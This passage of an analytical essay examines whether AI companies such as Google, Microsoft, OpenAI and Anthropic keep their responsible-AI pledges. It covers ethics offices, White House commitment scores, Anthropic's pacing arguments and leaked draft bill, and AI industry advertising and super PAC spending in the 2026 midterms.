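The old pledge might not have blocked this contract, because injuring people is not the principal purpose of a general-purpose model, but it would have obliged Google to explain how the contract was consistent with it. Google would also have given up more by keeping the pledge than in 2018, when thousands of employees were demanding that it leave a single project. By 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon had signed similar agreements, and the government had made military AI a priority. An insincere company would certainly have changed its mind under those conditions, but a sincere one could have too. I judge the pledge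 more harshly than the people who wrote it, because Google kept it for more than six years and then dropped it when it stood in the way of work the company wanted.

Google has broadened its definition of AI responsibility. On its public policy site, Google writes that people have come to associate the term with avoiding risks, but that the company also includes improving lives and addressing social and scientific problems. Under this definition, forecasting a flood counts as responsible conduct just as turning down a contract does.

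### What makes an ethics office more than a display?

A company that intends to keep its AI principles needs someone who can stop colleagues from breaking them. In *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*, Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025) explain how to tell whether an ethics office can do this. They judge ethics washing by whether a company does what it says, so outsiders can apply their test without knowing its motives.

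Their account of power comes from a 1971 theory of how departments influence one another. An office has power if it handles uncertainties that matter to the organisation, nobody else could easily do its job, and it is central, meaning that its work connects with that of other departments and that closing it would quickly and substantially disrupt the organisation. An office without power is symbolic, even if its staff are thoughtful.

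An outsider would want to know whether a company's ethics office can refuse to approve a product, whether it has ever done so, and whether product teams must consult it before a launch. It also matters who sets the office's budget, who can fire its members, and whether they may criticise the company after they leave. Two companies with ten ethicists each could both truthfully advertise that their ethicists reviewed products last year, even if only one gave them the power to stop a launch. At that company, the ethicists might have sent back five products out of 60. At the other, teams might have been free to ask for advice, and five did.

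Google's council would have failed this test even if it had survived. Its members were unpaid outsiders who would have met four times a year, and product teams could have ignored their advice. Microsoft's formal arrangements, as de Laat described them, look stronger. An internal committee advises all divisions, and an Office of Responsible AI reviews sensitive uses such as facial recognition.

Power alone is not enough. Biddle and colleagues describe offices that are too small for the company they oversee, that managers bypass when a deadline is close, or that help to hide misconduct. I also see a problem with their test of centrality. An office that had trained every engineer to spot ethical problems might be easy to close without disruption, at least for a year or two, because it had done its job well. I think it is better to ask whether an office has ever stopped anything than whether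 closing it would cause disruption.

Several companies have closed teams that helped put their AI principles into practice. In March 2023 the technology newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had laid off its entire ethics and society team, which helped designers apply the company's principles to products. The team had employed about 30 people in 2020. Microsoft said it remained committed to responsible AI and had increased the number of people working on it in its product teams and its Office of Responsible AI. That explanation is partly reasonable, since the office with the formal power of review survived. But the closure came while Microsoft was rushing to add OpenAI's models to its products, when designers probably needed the most help.

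OpenAI's case is harder to defend because its promise included a specific figure. In July 2023 it set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. It dissolved the team in May 2024, after both of the team's leaders resigned, and said it was integrating the work more deeply across its research. Jan Leike, one of the two leaders, wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products. OpenAI's reason could be a good one, since spreading safety researchers through a company can give them more access to product decisions. The company could have supported that reason by publishing how much computing power safety research received before and after the change.

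### How companies scored on their promises to the White House

Companies are easier to compare when they have made the same promises. Seven companies accepted eight voluntary commitments at the White House in July 2023, eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in 2024. They promised to test models for dangers, share information about risks, protect model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), reward outsiders who report flaws, mark AI-generated content, report publicly, and research risks to society. The eighth commitment, to use AI on "society's greatest challenges", made AI for good part of the promise.

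*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. A company scored a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that the answer was yes. Two of the researchers independently scored every company and agreed on about 76% of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

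OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Amazon and Meta each scored 67%, IBM 53%, Nvidia 50% and Apple 13%. The average was 53%. The top six were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum. Membership may have helped them, since they could share information about risks through the Forum, but these companies also had the most advanced models and the most staff to write about them.

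The companies scored worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, which does not fit its own count of zeros.) A company might have good reasons to keep quiet about its security, and some of the 11 mostly use other companies' models. The average of 34% for rewarding outsiders who report flaws is harder to excuse, because a reward scheme works only if people know about it.

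Some of the high scores are too generous. Companies averaged 92% for marking AI-generated sound and images, but half of them got the points automatically because they made no models that produce either. Meta scored a point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Every question counts equally, so a company gains as much from supporting AI education as from having a programme to catch employees who might steal its models.

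Companies scored poorly on ethics offices. Only Google and Inflection earned the point for empowering their trust and safety teams, because they built safety assessments into their pre-launch process and let the teams act against people who misuse the products. OpenAI did not earn the point, despite its high overall score.

Like de Laat's search, this measures disclosure as well as conduct. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish proof, so a low score doesn't show that a company broke a promise. A company with a high score may already have been testing its models, so the score doesn't show that the promise changed anything either. The original seven companies' commitments also applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so they covered none of the products the companies were selling when they signed.

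Wang and colleagues want future commitments to specify what evidence would show they were kept, and to require companies to report after six months on what they changed. Without such a requirement, companies mostly disclosed what helped them sell. All 16 had published an account of what their models can do, but none scored the point for helping citizens understand the technology, including its limitations.

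## How do companies that warn about AI use the promise of benefit?

OpenAI and Anthropic talk about AI's dangers very differently from IBM, which told officials that people often overstated the risks. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and their companies kept building it. When a company warns that its own product could cause extinction, the obvious objection is that it should stop building the product. OpenAI and Anthropic answer that objection largely by promising that AI will bring benefits.

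### The argument for building AI carefully

The fullest version of the answer comes from Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It rests on three premises:

- Many organisations can build powerful AI, so it will arrive whatever any one company does.
- A careful company among them lowers the risk from everyone's AI, because rivals copy its methods.
- The benefits to medicine, science and the poor are large enough to justify the risk that remains.

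Amodei concludes that the world is safer with Anthropic than it would be without it.

AI will arrive without any single company, since OpenAI and Google would carry on if Anthropic closed. But it would not arrive if they all stopped, and each company that joins makes the others more certain that nobody can stop. Amodei rejects a halt as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first. Yet in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asks democratic governments to help limit the pace of AI and to seek an understanding with China. If governments can enforce a slower pace, they have at least some power over whether companies build the technology at all.

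Other people use the same race to argue against rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls the claim that nations must abandon safety oversight to win the "Regulation Sacrifice" view. Amodei doesn't accept that claim, since he wants both an American lead and binding rules. But a company that justifies its existence by the need to keep up with rivals is badly placed to object when a government reasons the same way.

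Whether a careful AI company lowers the risk depends on how much it also speeds up the field. Suppose, to use invented figures, that AI would carry a 20% risk of disaster without the most careful company, and that rivals copy its methods, which cuts the risk to 15%. The company's success also pushes rivals to hurry, so powerful AI arrives two years sooner. If each lost year of safety research would have cut the risk by three percentage points, the risk is now 21%, slightly higher than if the company had never existed.

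Amodei writes that a leading company has more power to raise other companies' standards, but he concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". As evidence of this influence, he says he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies then take an interest. Amodei has a stake in this claim and offers only an anecdote, but the history of safety frameworks is consistent with it. In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy linking stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI published one that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. The British government had also asked companies for such policies, so Anthropic's example was not the only pressure on them.

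People who wanted to build AI carefully have also used this argument before, and both times they added a competitor to the race. OpenAI's founders started the company in 2015 partly because they worried about Google's lead, and Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI to start Anthropic because they wanted more attention to safety.

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and he writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Someone can accept all of this and still ask for delay, because vast benefits are a reason to build AI eventually but not necessarily this year. Amodei now partly agrees. He wrote in September that an extra year or two of work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, could greatly reduce the risk.

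Amodei also applies the argument against delay more narrowly than IBM did. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, he worries that slow regulators will hold up drugs and other products that AI helps to invent, but he wants binding rules for AI itself. A government could speed up its review of those products and still impose binding rules on AI. Readers of David Kenny's letter to Congress would have found it much harder to tell which delays harm patients and which harm only IBM.

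### What became of OpenAI's promise to humanity

OpenAI promised benefit and warned of harm in the same announcement in December 2015. Its founders set the goal of advancing AI in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", without needing to earn a return for investors. They added that it was hard to imagine "how much it could damage society if built or used incorrectly".

In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to ensure that artificial general intelligence, which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, "benefits all of humanity", and said its primary duty was to humanity. It also promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building such a system first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. Keeping this promise could be very expensive, but OpenAI would decide which projects were close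 enough and careful enough, so outsiders can hardly show that it broke the promise.

The legal structure behind these words has changed several times. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm, capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, and assigned anything above the caps to the non-profit. In November 2023 the non-profit's board dismissed Altman, who returned within five days after most of the staff threatened to leave. A year later OpenAI proposed to take control of the business away from the non-profit, then dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Under the restructuring it completed that October, investors' returns are no longer capped, and the non-profit appoints the company's directors and owns about 26% of it.

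Whether humanity gained from this depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Suppose, to simplify, that under the old caps investors would have taken the first $1 trillion of the company's value and the non-profit everything above that. If OpenAI is worth $500 billion, the non-profit would have nothing under the old rules and has $130 billion under the new ones. If OpenAI is worth $10 trillion, the non-profit would have $9 trillion under the old rules and has $2.6 trillion under the new ones. The non-profit therefore gets more from the new structure in ordinary futures, but much less in the future the charter was written for, in which a company builds machines that can do most of the world's work.

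OpenAI's non-profit said in its tax return for 2023 that its mission was to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its return for 2024 omitted "safely" and the words about financial return. Dropping the words about financial return reflects a real change in what OpenAI is, but the loss of "safely" matters less than it may seem, because the new text matches the wording of OpenAI's charter.

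### Which words OpenAI uses

OpenAI's talk of benefit could in principle crowd out its talk of danger. To see how the company's public vocabulary changed, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, collected 424 articles from its website, along with 30 research publications, dating from December 2015 to July 2025. They grouped related words, such as "safe" and "safety", into 75 concepts, then used software to count each concept by year and to cluster phrases with similar meanings. They also read the texts that mention ethics.

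Only 16 of the 424 web articles contained the word "ethics" or a variant of it, and 11 of those used it once. The article with the most mentions announced a new compliance officer, whose previous job title at Uber included the word. OpenAI had tagged 52 research articles "Ethics & Safety", but only seven of them used the word in the text. The word was more common in research publications, appearing in 31 of 180, and two of the three that used it most had outside co-authors.

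OpenAI's promise of benefit has not kept it from mentioning risk on its website. In 2024 its web articles mentioned safety 687 times, risk 386 times and benefiting humanity 18 times. Raw counts rise as a company publishes more, but ratios within a single year avoid this problem. OpenAI mentioned risk about five times for every mention of benefiting humanity in 2019, and about 21 times in 2024.

Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI avoids the vocabulary of academic and activist critics, who write about justice, autonomy and affected communities. They think this shifts authority towards technical staff and away from social scientists and the public. That is plausible, but they took the critics' vocabulary from earlier scholarship and did not collect critics' texts and count the words in them, as they did for OpenAI. Word counts can also mislead when a word has more than one meaning.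 The count for "policy" peaked in 2017 because in machine learning the word means a system's rule for choosing actions, and "safety" can refer to filtering rude answers or to preventing human extinction.

The paper also reports "significant ethics washing", but its evidence can't establish this because it covers only what OpenAI wrote. The charge also fits OpenAI poorly, since the company hardly ever mentions ethics. "Safety washing" would be a better charge, but supporting it would require comparing what OpenAI says with what it does.

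### Anthropic's essays on benefits and risks

Amodei at first wrote about the benefits and the dangers in separate essays. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he described how AI could compress decades of medical progress into a few years. He said he had seldom written about benefits before, partly because AI companies that do can sound like propagandists or seem to be distracting people from the downsides.

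Amodei's companion essay on the dangers, *The Adolescence of Technology*, followed in January 2026. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described it as a 38-page warning that humanity would soon have "almost unimaginable power" and might not be ready for it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, found the essay consistent with Amodei's earlier statements. Quartz thought it also read as a "positioning statement", because it came from the head of a leading lab who called the trillions of dollars at stake a trap.

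Since then, Anthropic has usually put the promise of benefit and the warning about risk side by side. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says in one sentence that AI able to build its own successors could bring "enormous good", and in the next that it might make humans more likely to lose control. Amodei opens his September essay with a paragraph on cures and follows it with one on cyberattacks, bioterrorism and loss of control.

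His requests to governments have also grown. He asked for transparency laws in 2025. By June 2026 he wanted mandatory testing modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration's, which can ground unsafe aircraft. In November he proposed a legal waiting period before a company may use a new model to help build the next one.

### Can safety research keep regulation away?

Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that tools which companies present as protective can also protect the companies from the law. Their argument doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Rui-Jie Yew is affiliated with the Berkeley centre that Stuart Russell founded to work on the control of AI, so the criticism doesn't come from people who think the dangers are imaginary.

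The framework comes from the law professor Tim Wu, who showed in 2003 how the designers of file-sharing software tried to get around copyright. Technology can help a company avoid an existing law. A company that encrypts messages so that it can't read them protects its users and also saves itself the cost of answering investigators. A company that trains a model on synthetic data, which a program generates, can argue that privacy law doesn't apply because it collected nothing from anyone.

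Companies can also use a technology to influence a law before it passes. They present openly released models as a source of innovation, and Google asked the European Union to exempt open-source software from its AI Act. The final act exempted much of it. Yew and Judge also say that alignment methods in which one AI system supervises another can make human oversight look unnecessary and obscure who is liable when something goes wrong. They cite an archive unit of the European Parliament, which wrote that Anthropic's method "ensures" that a model follows its rules. This is weak evidence of influence on the law, since archivists don't draft legislation.

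Yew and Judge's best example is evaluations, the tests for dangerous capabilities. In their safety frameworks, Anthropic and OpenAI describe these tests as strong or science-backed evidence of what a model can do. But OpenAI told the US government in 2023 that the science of such tests was "nascent", and Amodei wrote in 2024 that this was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". The companies thus treated the tests as good enough for their own rules but too immature to support legal ones. Yew and Judge add that companies fund much of the outside research meant to improve the tests, so waiting for better science may suit the companies.

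The strongest reply is that both statements can be true. If a test raises a false alarm one time in five, a company can sensibly use it by repeating it, but a government that banned products based on the result would ban many safe ones. Yew and Judge accept that the tools may well protect people. They mostly show how companies could use the tools against regulation, and seldom show that a particular rule changed as a result. *AI Safety* (2024) has a similar weakness. It notes that the wording of the EU's law shifted from the safety of people towards the safety of AI between 2021 and 2023, and attributes this to enthusiasm for "AI safety". But ChatGPT came out between those dates, which gave legislators a separate reason to change the wording.

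If a company is sincere in saying that it opposes binding rules for now because the science is immature, it should accept them once the science improves. Amodei said in June 2026 that the time for such rules had come. The bill Anthropic was showing to Congress a few months later is a better test of the company's sincerity than his statement.

### Are the warnings good for business?

Critics accuse these companies both of publicizing their warnings for their own gain and of hiding them behind talk of cures. According to the first charge, the warnings are meant either to advertise a product powerful enough to scare its makers or to bring about rules that rivals can't afford to follow. The second charge doesn't fit the companies' essays and web articles, where the warnings aren't hard to find. It may be fairer as a criticism of their advertising, since a customer who sees a lab's commercials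 but never opens a 38-page essay may hear only about the benefits.

A company whose warnings are only publicity has little reason to risk business over them. Anthropic has done so at least once. In early 2026 it refused to let the Defense Department use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the department designated it a supply chain risk, a label that threatened its business with military contractors. A federal judge granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction on 26 March, according to LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, but the company could not have counted on that when it refused. The dispute concerned how a customer would use AI, however, so it is weak evidence of whether Anthropic would stop building a model it thought dangerous.

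In November 2026, Anthropic promised that for 14 days after training a new frontier model, it would not use that model in research to make later models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the company said the wait could become longer over time. Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites Reuters as reporting that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, several times what his own company adopted, and that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the news. Shares move for many reasons, but investors evidently did not see the delay as a heavy cost.

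The delay may not add much safety either. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, put the waiting periods into a forecasting model of how AI speeds up its own development. A 14-day wait for each new model postponed superintelligence by 37 days in total, and a 60-day wait by 126. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped for a delay of a year or two. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a driver doing 90 km/h in fog near the Grand Canyon, and Anthropic's offer to slowing down to 85.

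Still, a company that alone gives up six weeks in a close race does sacrifice something, and no company acting alone can do what a law could. How a company responds to particular laws is therefore more informative than its voluntary pledges. Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in 2023, but two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". Neither sincerity nor a plan to burden rivals easily explains this record. A simpler explanation is that he adapted to what each government wanted to hear, though he may also have changed his mind.

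### The bill that Anthropic took to Congress

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. According to Bot Mutiny's summary in *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine AI companies and their most advanced models. The companies could pay the evaluators if the payment didn't depend on the result. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing over $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control.

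"Imminent" is a hard standard for this kind of danger to meet. A 2% chance that a model helps someone kill a million people amounts to 20,000 expected deaths, but a judge might well decline to call a 2% chance imminent.

Anthropic's draft bill angered safety advocates. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compared it with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. Both would require outside evaluation, but Anthropic's draft would let evaluators work without a licence and certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Yew and Judge had already compared evaluators with credit-rating agencies, which gave good ratings to the banks that paid them.

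To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would weigh how blocking it would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not require the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model on the market. Both bills would override state laws on frontier AI, but Anthropic's would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim credited the draft with stronger provisions on company security and on AI that automates AI research.

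The draft also falls short of what Amodei had asked for in June. He had wanted the government to authorise and inspect private evaluators and hold them to set standards. The draft would also have overridden safety laws in California, New York and Illinois that he had credited Anthropic with helping to pass. In June, Anthropic had urged Congress not to block state rules unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law, according to Sunil (2026), in *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*. But Amodei had always asked for safeguards against arbitrary decisions, and the company had good reason to want a judge involved after its fight with the Defense Department.

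This bill is poor evidence for the theory that Anthropic warns of disaster to burden its competitors, because a company with that aim would be unlikely to write such gentle rules. It fits better with Mowshowitz's view, quoted by Hashim, that Anthropic fears enforcement against itself more than a government unable to enforce rules on everyone. Some people still accuse Amodei of wanting to crush open-source rivals, as 凤凰网's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes. The June proposal supports them in one respect, because a power to reverse a release is harder on developers who publish their models, since nobody can recall the copies. But it covered only models above a threshold of computing power, and Anthropic's own would be among the first to qualify.

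Anthropic's public response to its leaked draft AI bill changed over two months. A spokesperson first told Politico that the draft contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". Gold (2026) said in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* that criticism of the draft had put the company on the defensive. After that criticism, Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, called the wording on state laws "not precise enough", and Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company would rewrite it.

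Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Cimino's longer explanation. Cimino wrote that the draft translated Anthropic's published framework into legal language at lawmakers' request, and that Amodei's ideas about pacing were too new to include. This explains why the draft differs from the September essay, but not why it differs from the June proposals. Mowshowitz objected that a company that circulates a bill is telling Congress what it would settle for.

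In December Amodei replied to Bullock in a long post, which 凤凰网's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026) translated into Chinese. He took responsibility for the mistakes of presenting the text as if it were a complete bill and making its limits on state law too broad. He also said he had never read the text, because it was not a serious attempt to pass a law. This is hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's October statement.

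Amodei denied that Anthropic had given up on strict rules. He wrote that it had pushed for bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts that were stronger than California's, and that it would now support mandatory audits, evaluators with the same kind of access as employees, waiting periods and the power to hold back a dangerous model. He added that federal law should mainly set a minimum that states may exceed. If Anthropic supports a bill with those terms, it will be accepting limits that its own draft left out.

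## Have the advertising and political campaigns of 2025 and 2026 changed public opinion?

To win over the public, AI companies and their investors paid for commercials that presented AI as good for ordinary people, and they financed political groups that backed or attacked candidates for Congress. Most Americans stayed wary of AI, and more of them came to oppose data centres. Polls can't show whether the spending made a difference, because they don't measure what Americans would have thought without it.

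### What the advertisements promised

Meta released its 60-second film, "The future is for everyone", in July 2026. *Meta bets on people in a wildly optimistic AI promo* (Hall, 2026) reports that Meta showed the film on its own platforms and paid to place it in other media, but gives no budget. "We're betting on people, and we like those odds," Meta tells viewers. In an accompanying post, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta was focused on making sure that "the benefits of technology are distributed to everyone". IBM had pointed to cancer and Google to floods, whereas Meta promised to share the gains. Many Americans doubt that they will see any gains, so Meta addressed a real worry, but a film can't show whether the company will keep its promise.

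Anthropic ran a commercial for its chatbot, Claude, at about the same time, telling viewers that there is "hope in hard questions" (Wilkins, 2026, *The AI Industry Has Acted So Badly*). The message suits a company that warns about its own technology, because it presents the worries as reasonable and the company as taking them seriously.

At the end of August, a group called Build American AI began a third campaign in Ohio, Wisconsin and Kansas, advertising the benefits of data centres. *Billionaires Pouring Money Into Ads* (Wilkins, 2026) names the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, among the group's backers. The campaign cost "millions of dollars", but the group has not disclosed an exact figure. Its spokesperson said that driving investment away would deprive Americans of good jobs and weaken communities. IBM had made the same argument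 against delay, but about losing cures instead of local jobs.

Companies also announced programmes that people could join. Branch, of the consumer group Public Citizen, lists Meta's academy for training tradespeople to build data centres, Anthropic's fellowships for young people in non-profits, and a plan by OpenAI and Microsoft to train teachers to use AI. He calls these programmes public relations, though he concedes that each may help somebody. They also help companies find workers and customers, which the companies would want even if everyone already liked them.

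### Medicine as an answer to the backlash

The AI labs have especially emphasized medicine. *AI giants lean into health care to stall public backlash* (Bettelheim, 2026), an Axios article, describes this as an attempt to repair the industry's image. Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic hoped for "incredible results in the coming years" in biology and medicine. Nvidia and the drug company Eli Lilly are building a $1 billion laboratory, and Isomorphic Labs, Google's drug-discovery spin-off, raised $2.1 billion. Lloyd Price, who advises on mergers in digital health, told Axios that the push was "a bit of a hearts-and-minds play" and also a way to find new revenue.

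I doubt that image is the main reason. A company that only wanted better headlines could get them for far less than $1 billion, and drugs are a large market. A successful drug would also bring in both money and admiration. The labs risk making promises too early, as IBM did with Watson. Price said he often hears people ask where AI has contributed directly to a drug discovery. Promoting AI's medical uses also draws attention to one of its dangers, because a model that is good at biology may help someone make a weapon. Anthropic restricted its Claude Fable 5 model for that reason.

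Medicine and science seem to be the industry's most persuasive subjects. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, January 2026) reported on a survey of almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that opposes federal limits on state AI laws. The survey showed people quotations without naming their sources. Among voters, 38% agreed and 18% disagreed with Sam Altman's claim that AI will greatly improve life by speeding up science. Only 32% agreed, and 31% disagreed, with Andreessen's claim that AI may be the best thing "our civilization has ever created" and that developing it is a moral duty.

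Both quotations won less agreement than those from two critics. Senator Josh Hawley's charge that AI works against the working man drew agreement from 44% of respondents, and Pope Leo XIV's call for AI's builders to "cultivate moral discernment" drew agreement from 60%, though few people would oppose moral discernment. The quotations differ in many ways besides their subject, and agreeing with one doesn't mean it changed a person's mind.

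Bigger medical promises may also put people off. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which people turned a dial to show their reactions while listening to a script. Many did not believe the optimistic script's claims that AI would bring rapid gains in health and longevity or solve its own energy problem. Engagious was looking for a persuasive case for safety rules, and it isn't clear how hard it tried to write a good case against them.

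### How the political groups work

A super PAC is an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it acts independently of candidates. Two networks of super PACs have spent most of the AI industry's election money, and the networks disagree with each other.

Leading the Future, a super PAC that started in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) reports that the group has received $125 million from Brockman and his wife Anna, and from Andreessen, Horowitz and their investment firm. It gives most of its money to other super PACs. By early November, filings showed it had paid out about $52 million, including $20 million to Think Big, which advertises to Democrats, and $20 million to American Mission, which advertises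 to Republicans. It also reportedly pays for Build American AI's commercials.

If the network took in $125 million and Leading the Future paid out $52 million, about $73 million should remain. But it ended the campaign with just over $20 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The difference isn't evidence of wrongdoing, because the filings lag behind the spending and some money may have gone out through other parts of the network. Separately, *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), summarising an investigation by The Intercept, reports that the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and that a watchdog alleges this broke federal disclosure rules.

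Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, is centred on Public First Action, a "social welfare" non-profit that does not have to name its donors. Anthropic has announced that it gave the non-profit $40 million. The non-profit has passed about $24 million to three super PACs, one for each party and one for both. Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Anthropic stipulated that the non-profit could not use the company's money on elections. This restriction is weaker than it seems, because if the non-profit would have advertised about AI policy anyway, Anthropic's gift can pay for those advertisements and free other donors' money for elections.

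Some of Public First Action's advertisements did discuss AI. In February 2026, the group urged people in northern New Jersey to tell their representative to oppose a bill that would block state protections against AI scams, according to a New York Times report quoted by Currier (2026) in *Backed by Anthropic, a Super PAC Group Begins an Ad Blitz*.

The super PACs' advertisements for candidates were often about subjects other than AI. Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns. In advertisements that did not mention AI, Think Big praised a Democrat in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA", and American Mission, funded by the same donors, praised a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". Public First's super PACs also left AI out of their advertisements in Texas, where they supported a Republican and a Democrat with opposite messages about Trump.

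An advertisement that doesn't mention AI can hardly change what viewers think of AI. It must be meant to help elect a friendly candidate or to show other politicians what the network can do to them. So we should not count most of this money as an attempt to change public opinion, or a lost race as a failure to change it.

### What the money bought in the midterms

White's *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (2026) totals federal filings and finds that AI groups spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. About $50 million of it helped Democrats and $29 million helped Republicans. Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026) puts outside spending on all congressional races at $3.69 billion, so AI groups supplied about 2%.

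The biggest fight was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million for him, by Stan's figures. (Sledge's total for both networks is lower, at $21.3 million.) Bores lost despite the greater spending on his side, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and held similar views. Bores said the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

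After that the networks grew cautious. They had spent $50.7 million in the primaries, but by late October only 5% of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people dislike data centres. If he is right, the campaign adapted to public opinion more than it changed it.

Among close general-election races, Leading the Future spent the most on South Carolina's Senate race, where it supported the Republican Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline." Stan puts the network's spending there at $4.8 million, while White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counts nearly $4.1 million. In North Carolina, Laurie Buckhout won a Republican primary with $509,000 of support from the network, then lost to a Democrat.

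Public First's record was mixed. It spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican who lost his seat. It spent $960,000 to help an Alabama Republican in a primary, but that candidate lost in November. It also backed Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, in his primary, and he kept his seat. A third group, the conservative Alliance for a Better Future, bought an advertisement in Kansas that praised AI and warned that left-wing politicians would regulate it "for their benefit", but the candidate the group backed lost.

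Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, correctly concluded that groups in favour of faster AI had struggled to turn spending into victories, but those results are a poor measure of AI's influence. Democrats won control of Congress that year, and most Republicans backed by either network in the closest races lost. A group that supported Republicans in close races was likely to do badly whatever it said about AI. White's tally of $74.7 million spent on the losing side of competitive races is no better a measure, because $64 million of that was cryptocurrency money in a single Ohio race.

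Win rates can also mislead, by overstating a super PAC's influence. Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC, advertised a success rate of about 92%. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races. Leading the Future also put most of its general-election money into safe seats, so it could claim many winners who didn't need its help.

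### What voters heard from the other side

Democrats and their allies also advertised about AI. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for Congress or governor in which they ran advertisements attacking technology companies, and estimated that the advertisements cost $60 million. It found two such advertisements from 2020 to 2024. Tech Oversight campaigns against these companies and wants Democrats to keep running the advertisements, so it has a reason to count generously. Some of its examples are more about billionaires' links to Trump than about AI.

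More than 700 candidates ran digital advertisements about data centres, according to *AI Data Centers Emerge as a Hot Topic for Political Ads* (Greenwood, 2026). *Political ads about data centers turn sharply negative, Pew analysis finds* (2026) reports that advertisers spent almost $12 million on the subject on Facebook and Instagram between 27 July and 24 October, and that the messages became much more critical. In the last week Democrats spent another $4 million to test anxiety about AI in swing districts, according to *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz* (Curi, 2026).

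The industry's super PACs often avoided the subject of AI, so many voters in close races may have heard more political advertising against AI than for it.

### What the polls measured

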